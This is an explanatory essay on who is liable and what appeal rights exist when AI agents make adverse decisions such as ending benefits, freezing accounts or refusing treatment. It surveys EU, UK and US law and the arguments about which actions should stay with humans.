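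The caseworker had 300 closures to sign in an eight-hour day, which left 96 seconds for each. If checking the pay slips for one closure takes five minutes, checking all 300 would have taken her 25 hours. She could have refused to sign what she hadn't checked, but her employer had made careful review impossible.

Dana's form also contained a mistake, which her own agent may have caused. She reported 1,900 dollars a month, which is two paydays, but she is paid 26 times a year, so her income averages about 2,058 dollars a month. The mistake didn't cause the closure, because both figures are below the limit of 2,200 dollars.

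### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control it. The maker of a learning machine can't fully do either, and it makes little sense to blame the machine, so there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible for some harms. Dana's closure seems to fit. No programmer wrote a rule that treats three paydays as a normal month, and the agent might have handled the next file differently.

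The usual reply is that whoever chose to deploy the agent is answerable for the harm it causes. An office that deploys an agent knows it will make some mistakes, even if it can't predict which ones. Similarly, a farmer who leaves a gate open is responsible if his cattle cause an accident, even though he couldn't predict which car they would walk in front of. Employers also usually have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even when they could not have foreseen it.

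This reply is convincing about who should repair the harm, but less so about blame. Suppose the office had tested the agent on five years of files and given caseworkers plenty of time, but a rare error still got through. It would be harsh to blame anyone, yet the office would still owe Dana her money.

It can also be hard to say who made the choice. One firm trains the model, another builds the agent, a third supplies the payroll tool, and a ministry may tell the office to use all of it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and note that the companies behind an agent's tools often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. Institutions can take advantage of the confusion. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes "moral outsourcing", in which developers and deployers shift blame to the AI system,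 as the office would if it told Dana that "the system" had closed her case.

The law can avoid much of this problem by letting the injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties and leaving that party to recover a share from the others. EU law does this for defective products and breaches of data protection law.

### Contract and negligence

In agency law, a company is bound by what its representatives agree to within their authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it isn't an agent in this sense, but electronic contract law often binds the person or company using it in the same way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A customer whose AI agent buys the wrong insurance therefore can't cancel the contract just because software made the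 purchase.

Dana has no contract with the office's supplier, but the office does. It may be able to recover from the supplier what it pays her, unless the contract limits the supplier's liability. Gardhouse and colleagues cite experience in the United States, where software providers have sometimes left their users to manage risks that the users may have little practical control over.

Negligence doesn't require a contract. A well-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, although it concerned a chatbot, not an agent. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund.

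The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

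The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have done better. Dana's case is different because Moffatt acted on false information, whereas the benefits agent stopped Dana's payment without her doing anything. The ruling is still useful to her because it didn't treat software as separate from the organisation that uses it.

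Dana would find it difficult to win an ordinary negligence claim. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses, and some protect benefits offices in particular. In the late 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that an official who wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, partly because the claimant could appeal.

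### The new product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires an injured person to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the firm that trained the model.

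Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that, under the corrected text, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its national law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

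Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

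But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy don't qualify by themselves. If a hospital's agent orders ten times the right dose, the injured patient can claim medical costs and lost earnings. Dana can't claim her lost food money, though she might have a claim if a defect in the agent made her ill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise describes companies that sell agents under their own brand as liable for harm to people but not for purely financial loss. The directive is therefore much more useful in health care than in finance or benefits.

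The UK may also start treating software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this on 8 October 2026. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that might have helped people like Dana more. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, including some for financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves such claims mainly to national law, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

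*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with agents have since reopened the debate, including over harm during testing. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. It is too early to judge the Act because parts of it are not yet in force, but it doesn't decide who compensates a victim. Gardhouse and colleagues note that individuals have no right to sue under it.

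### Consumer law and public law

Consumer law could help Dana against the provider of the agent on her phone. In the UK, for instance, if she pays for the agent, the provider must perform the service with reasonable care and skill, and can't use its terms to escape that duty. She could have a claim if the agent had entered the wrong income from correct pay slips and she had lost her benefit as a result. Consumer law is of little use against the benefits office, because she isn't its customer.

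Public law is the most direct way to get the benefit back. Dana only has to show that the office got her income wrong or failed to follow the required procedure, not that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. Most benefits systems let claimants appeal on the facts. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and it can also look at the practice behind many decisions. But the court often sends a case back to the same office for a new decision, and it rarely awards damages. If Dana borrowed money at high interest to buy food, she might get her benefit restored and still have to pay the interest herself.

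### When do an agent's steps become one automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object first. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA*, an organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A statute could therefore allow Dana's office to automate closures.

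An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision into steps. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a simple version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. The agency gave her the score but would not reveal how it had weighted her data. It argued that it had only produced a score and that its business partners made the decisions.

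The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as a preparatory act. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* points out that people would then also have trouble getting an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one, having made no decision, and the bank generally would not have the information. The ruling relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so it may not cover a score that lenders treat as one factor among many.

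In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court explained what an organisation must tell people about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome could be. For Dana, that would mean showing the outcome with two paydays counted in her income instead of three. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

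No ruling yet applies these principles to an AI agent. The office might argue that matching the payroll data and drafting the letter were only preparation, and that the caseworker made the decision when she signed. After SCHUFA, that argument looks weak if caseworkers nearly always sign. It makes sense to treat the agent's steps as one automated decision unless a person with the information, time and authority to change the result actually considers it. Otherwise, an office could avoid Article 22 by adding a signature that makes no difference.

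A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether caseworkers are really deciding. Suppose an agent proposes closing 1,000 cases and 50 of the proposals are wrong. A careless team rejects 5 of the wrong ones and approves the other 995 proposals. A careful team rejects 45 and approves 955. Both teams approve almost all the proposals, but only the careful team is really deciding. A court would learn more from how often caseworkers reject wrong proposals than from how often they agree with the agent.

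The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for a breach, including for financial loss. If the office had unlawfully automated Dana's closure, or used inaccurate data about her income, she could claim for the harm this caused. For someone in the EU who has lost only money, this may be a better route than the product liability directive.

The UK changed its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most decisions that have significant effects, as long as they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature that doesn't affect the decision shouldn't count as human involvement here either. Under this change, Dana's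 protection would be the right to challenge an automated closure afterwards, instead of a rule preventing it.

### The AI Act's dates and right to an explanation

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as deciding on benefits, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

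Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so the caseworker's signature would not remove it. However, it depends on the high-risk category, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. It also doesn't give Dana a right to a new decision.

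Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to agents. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but when an agent allocates scarce housing aid, there may be no single correct answer to measure it against. The Act also requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, but the researchers say it does not clearly require deployers to use all of those oversight measures.

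They also doubt that regulators can enforce the Act. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, while METR employs 30 people mainly to assess the risks of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information about agents in a central body and making more use of contract law, tort law (which covers negligence) and financial regulation.

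They analyse the law, not its enforcement, which has yet to begin for high-risk systems. Their criticism is also stronger for general-purpose agents than for Dana's. Her benefits agent has a clear purpose, and there is a correct way to calculate her income, so the Act's accuracy requirement fits it fairly well.

### US state laws on consequential decisions

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and state laws differ widely. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in "consequential decisions", which include decisions about loans, health care, insurance and essential government services. As passed, the law required deployers to give people notice, reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In 2025 the legislature postponed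 the law's start from February to June 2026 while lawmakers reconsidered it, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model for other states than as a guide to what people in Colorado can claim now.

California has used its privacy law instead. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care must notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. People can often opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human. These rules apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public benefits office.

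Texas has a narrower law, in force since January 2026. It mainly prohibits certain intentional harms and requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but it creates no general right to appeal to a human. The future of all these laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

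An American claimant like Dana therefore has to rely mainly on older law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. They must be able to answer the evidence against them, and an impartial person must decide and give reasons. These protections apply whether a caseworker or an agent proposed the closure.

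### What a person needs in order to appeal

Dana first needs notice that reaches her before the payment stops. It should tell her that an agent took part, how long she has to object, and whom to contact. A message in an online account she rarely opens is not enough.

The notice must also give reasons she can check. It should list the three paydays so that she can answer in one phone call, rather than say only "Your income exceeds the limit," which would leave her guessing. If she disagrees, the office should give her the pay data and the record of the agent's actions without waiting for her to ask the right technical question, because she can't know which tool call went wrong.

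Dana then needs a person who can change the result. An employee who can only read out the agent's explanation, or who has to ask the supplier to reopen the file, is no use to her. The reviewer should start from the pay slips and should not be the caseworker who approved the closure. Dana may also need help from an adviser, or an evening hearing by phone, since a day off work would cost her 95 dollars in wages.

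Finally, the office should keep paying her until it has decided the appeal. In SNAP, a state normally has 60 days to decide after a household asks for a hearing. Payments continue in the meantime if the household asks in time, but only until its current approval period ends. This is a serious gap for someone like Dana, whose agent made its mistake at the yearly renewal. If her old approval expires before the hearing, she can lose her benefits while she waits, even if her appeal is correct.

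Continuing payments during appeals costs money because some people will lose. Suppose that 100 households appeal, each receives 300 dollars a month, and decisions take two months. If 60 households win, an office that stops payments during appeals withholds 36,000 dollars from people who were entitled to it. An office that keeps paying gives 24,000 dollars to people who weren't, and can try to recover it. Withholding money is usually the worse mistake, since a family can repay money in instalments but can't make up for missed meals. Fear of having to repay can still stop people from asking for their payments to continue, so the notice should explain how repayment would work.

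An appeal normally corrects only the case of the person who brings it. If an agent wrongly closed 1,000 cases because of the same payday error, and one household in ten appealed and won, 900 households would still be without their benefit. Whoever upholds Dana's appeal should therefore be able to order the office to find and reopen the other cases.

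## Are there actions that should never be delegated to an agent?

An appeal usually starts after the harm has begun, so some writers would ban certain automated decisions or systems. They disagree about what to ban, and three actions help test their arguments: an insurer's agent refuses to pay for a treatment, a bank's agent freezes an account, and the agent in the invented case ends Dana's benefit.

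### Fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the top level of their scale of autonomy, agents that write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. Of the 14 values they consider, more autonomy mainly raises the risk to privacy, safety and security, while for efficiency and a few others it can increase both benefits and risks. They draw the line at writing code because developers otherwise control which code an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own programs could create security breaches that nobody foresaw.

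Their example is from 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

A ban on full autonomy would not prevent any of the three actions. The benefits agent uses tools that people gave it, and it can end Dana's benefit with a single call to one of them. But narrower limits may depend on such a ban. An office gains little by withholding the tool for stopping payments if the agent can write its own.

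Few of the critics defend agents without limits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to Mitchell and colleagues, but it advocates agents that prove their identity, stay within what their users have delegated, and owe those users a duty of loyalty. It also concedes that collusion and cascading failures remain dangers. On the other side, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) offers 12 arguments for human oversight without opposing autonomy itself. The harder question is which actions to forbid even to an agent that already has limits.

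### Waiting until someone can assess the risk

The precautionary argument is that nobody should deploy a system whose risks they can't assess. The UN human rights office takes the same position on states' use of AI in sensitive areas. Eguiluz and colleagues defend early regulation with David Collingridge's dilemma. People can't foresee a technology's harms while it is new, and by the time they can, the technology is expensive and difficult to change. For example, a benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers would find it hard to stop using its agent.

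They also cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led the United States to require rigorous trials of new medicines. This is a good argument for testing before release, but not for a permanent ban, since a drug that passes its trials can go on sale.

How long an agent should be kept out of use as a precaution depends partly on how soon people can discover its mistakes. A benefits office can run the agent on last year's files and compare its answers with carefully checked ones. A bank may need months to establish whether a customer was laundering money. An insurer may never learn how refusing treatment affected a patient, because her illness could worsen years later and nobody can know how she would have fared with the treatment. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when an agent would have the power to refuse treatment.

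### Decisions that people owe each other

According to the dignity argument, people owe it to each other to make some decisions themselves, even when a machine would reach the same answer. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) bases this on "recognition respect", the respect that everyone deserves simply for being a human moral agent. A doctor or judge shows it by understanding what a decision means for one particular person's life and taking responsibility for it. In her view, an AI system can't do either, however accurate it is. One of her examples is a patient who is denied coverage for a life-saving treatment.

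Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because an official who has to apply a rule to a real family must keep facing the question of whether the rule is good. But human involvement doesn't guarantee this reflection. In the Dutch childcare affair, officials took back a whole year's allowance from parents over a missing signature.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people necessarily show more respect than machines. An official in an overloaded system may rank a claimant hastily or dislike her, and she has to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger. An impersonal program might spare her that. Huq concludes that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of that right. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections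 for privacy, equality and fair procedure.

Even so, Huq would keep machines out of morally charged judgements. He was writing about systems that classify and predict, not agents that also act on the result. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more broadly to the idea that machines must be an improvement because people are so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

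The dignity argument is strongest when an insurer refuses a life-saving treatment, though having a clinician sign the refusal without considering the patient doesn't satisfy it. It is weaker for a frozen account, because the customer mostly needs safe access to her money. In Dana's case, its strength depends on why the office wants to end her benefit. Averaging her wages is arithmetic, and she would probably prefer a correct answer from a machine to a wrong one from a kind caseworker. Deciding whether she had a good reason for sending her pay slips late requires a judgement about her life, and she can reasonably expect a person to make it.

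### The case for delegation

People also make slow, biased and mistaken decisions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that lawmakers judge AI by its failures without comparing it with the people who do the work now. She blames this partly on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what is already in place. She thinks the law should require automation where it does better than people and, in some circumstances, prohibit people from intervening. For example, planes may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if they use autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough.

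Refusing to automate can do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, abandoned a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 and returned to human decisions, which found them at a far lower rate. But he also recounts a case where automation did harm. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

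Lobel is right to ask for a comparison, and in the earlier hypothetical office the staff made four times as many errors as the agent. But much of her evidence concerns diagnosis, driving and prediction. One study she cites found that algorithmic tools improved the work of child welfare caseworkers, which supports helping caseworkers more than it supports replacing them. Autopilot also does a narrow task that instruments can check continuously, unlike an agent that decides whether a patient needs an operation.

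The need for speed is a stronger reason to delegate in some of the three cases than in others. A bank that suspects theft may need its agent to act before an analyst is free. Delay mostly hurts people who are waiting for approval. A quick refusal of treatment helps a patient only by letting her appeal sooner, and Dana gains nothing from losing her benefit faster.

People who can't afford an adviser may gain the most from having their own agent, which could explain a refusal and draft an appeal overnight. Limits on what institutions delegate needn't restrict such an agent. But as Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* points out, not everyone can withstand technology's failures. Dana's agent should therefore be allowed to prepare her appeal, but not to withdraw it without asking her.

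### Should granting and refusing follow the same rule?

techUK's *Agentic AI and human rights* (2026), a guest article for a British technology trade association, would require human authorisation whenever an agent's decision may materially affect someone's rights, livelihood, access to services or reputation. This would cover all three actions. Read literally, it would also cover approving a benefit, so a family that plainly qualifies would have to wait for a caseworker.

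An alternative is to let the agent approve applications but not refuse them, much as Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to make any recommendation against payment. Suppose 1,000 households apply for a benefit and 900 of them qualify. The agent gives 700 of the 900 an approval the same day, wrongly approves 10 that don't qualify, and sends the other 290 applications to caseworkers.

The agent can still do harm under this arrangement. Of the 290 households in the queue, 200 qualify, but a caseworker may be suspicious of them because the agent didn't approve them. If the agent has trouble with irregular wages, the households that wait will mostly be those with irregular wages. Fraudsters may also learn what gets through. If they submit 100 more false applications like the 10 that passed, the office could end up with 110 wrong approvals. Random checks and limits on the amounts would reduce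 the loss, but some genuine applicants would have to wait for the checks.

Wrong approvals can harm people as well as budgets. An unnecessary operation may injure the patient, and a family granted a benefit by mistake may have to repay it after spending it. If a bank's agent wrongly releases a frozen account, a fraud victim may lose her savings. When a hospital has one intensive-care bed left, giving it to one patient means refusing another.

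In most cases, such as small insurance claims, it makes sense to be stricter about refusals than approvals, because the institution usually bears the loss from a wrong approval. Approvals need the same caution when they can injure someone or take something from another person.

### Three compromises

One compromise lets agents decide but gives people the right to a human decision on request. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces versions of this right from a French law of 1978 through Article 22 of the GDPR to a Chinese law of 2021 and an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023. He argues that it is becoming a universal human right, though its form varies from a ban on some automated decisions to an opt-out or an appeal. But Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it has failed at all its aims, including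 accuracy and dignity. He wants human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", which could mean letting claimants help set the agent's rules or having someone examine its decisions as a whole.

A right to human review on request protects people who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it. It may also increase total errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who persuade fallible human reviewers to raise their children's deservedly low grades. Something similar could happen at an insurer whose agent wrongly refuses treatment to 30 of 1,000 patients and makes no other mistakes. Ten of those 30 patients appeal and 8 win. Another 100 patients, whom the agent rightly refused, also appeal, and reviewers wrongly approve 20. Total errors rise from 30 to 42, but wrongful refusals fall from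 30 to 22. If a wrongful refusal is much worse than an unnecessary approval, the appeals have still done some good.

Another compromise is to give an agent more autonomy as its measured performance justifies it. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that developers first record why a task needs an agent instead of something simpler. A written policy would then divide the agent's authority into tiers and set out what it may do. They object that developers now make such choices in prompts and tool settings, where they are hard to see. A benefits office could read the policy and know what it was agreeing to before the agent handled any cases.

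Earned autonomy protects people only if the agent is tested on the power it is about to receive. An agent that has only approved applications has no record of refusing them. A benefits office could have it make practice refusals and compare them with the decisions of caseworkers who haven't seen its answers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, the agent would need to make about 3,000 correct refusals in a row (0.999 to the 3,000th power is just under 5%). An office that ends 500 benefits a year would need six years to collect that many cases, and it might have to start again with a new version of the model.

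The narrowest ban would cover only adverse actions that nobody can fully undo. Any of the three actions can fall into this group, depending on the circumstances. A patient can wait for a second decision about some treatments, but not about an urgent cancer drug. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, but that won't help a customer who has already missed a rent payment.

| Action | What the agent may do alone | What a person must decide |
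|---|---|---|
| Refusing a treatment | Approve routine, low-risk requests and ask for missing records | Any refusal, urgently if waiting could harm the patient |
| Freezing an account | Hold one suspicious transfer for a few hours | Whether to block the whole account |
| Ending a benefit | Tell the household what seems wrong and ask for evidence | Whether to stop the payment |

This protects people who would never think to complain, which a right that applies only on request can't do. It takes staff time, and a thief who makes several transfers may take more money before an analyst blocks the account. It also fails if the person merely signs what the agent proposes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn about policymakers who try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process.

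A narrow ban on agents taking these three actions seems the best starting point, because nobody has yet shown that agents can take them safely. An institution could also give people the right to have a human decide the less serious actions that agents still take alone.

### Facts and values

Better evidence would resolve some of this disagreement. Suppose a large, careful trial found that an agent wrongly refused one treatment in 1,000, while clinicians wrongly refused 20. Someone who objected only out of precaution should then accept the agent, at least for patients like those in the trial. Lobel would probably say that the insurer had a duty to use it. Susienka would still object, because her argument does not depend on the agent making mistakes. She accepts, though, that delay or biased human decisions might sometimes make AI the best option available, and she would let public debate decide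 where that is the case.

Other evidence could show how much harm waiting does, or whether people feel more respected when a human decides. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. Neither survey covered agents that refuse treatment or end benefits.

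No trial can determine how many unnecessary approvals an insurer should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, or whether a correct refusal from a machine wrongs the patient. Susienka does not want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, and an insurer could similarly let patients choose between an agent and a clinician. But patients would not have much of a choice if the agent answered the same day and the clinician took six months.
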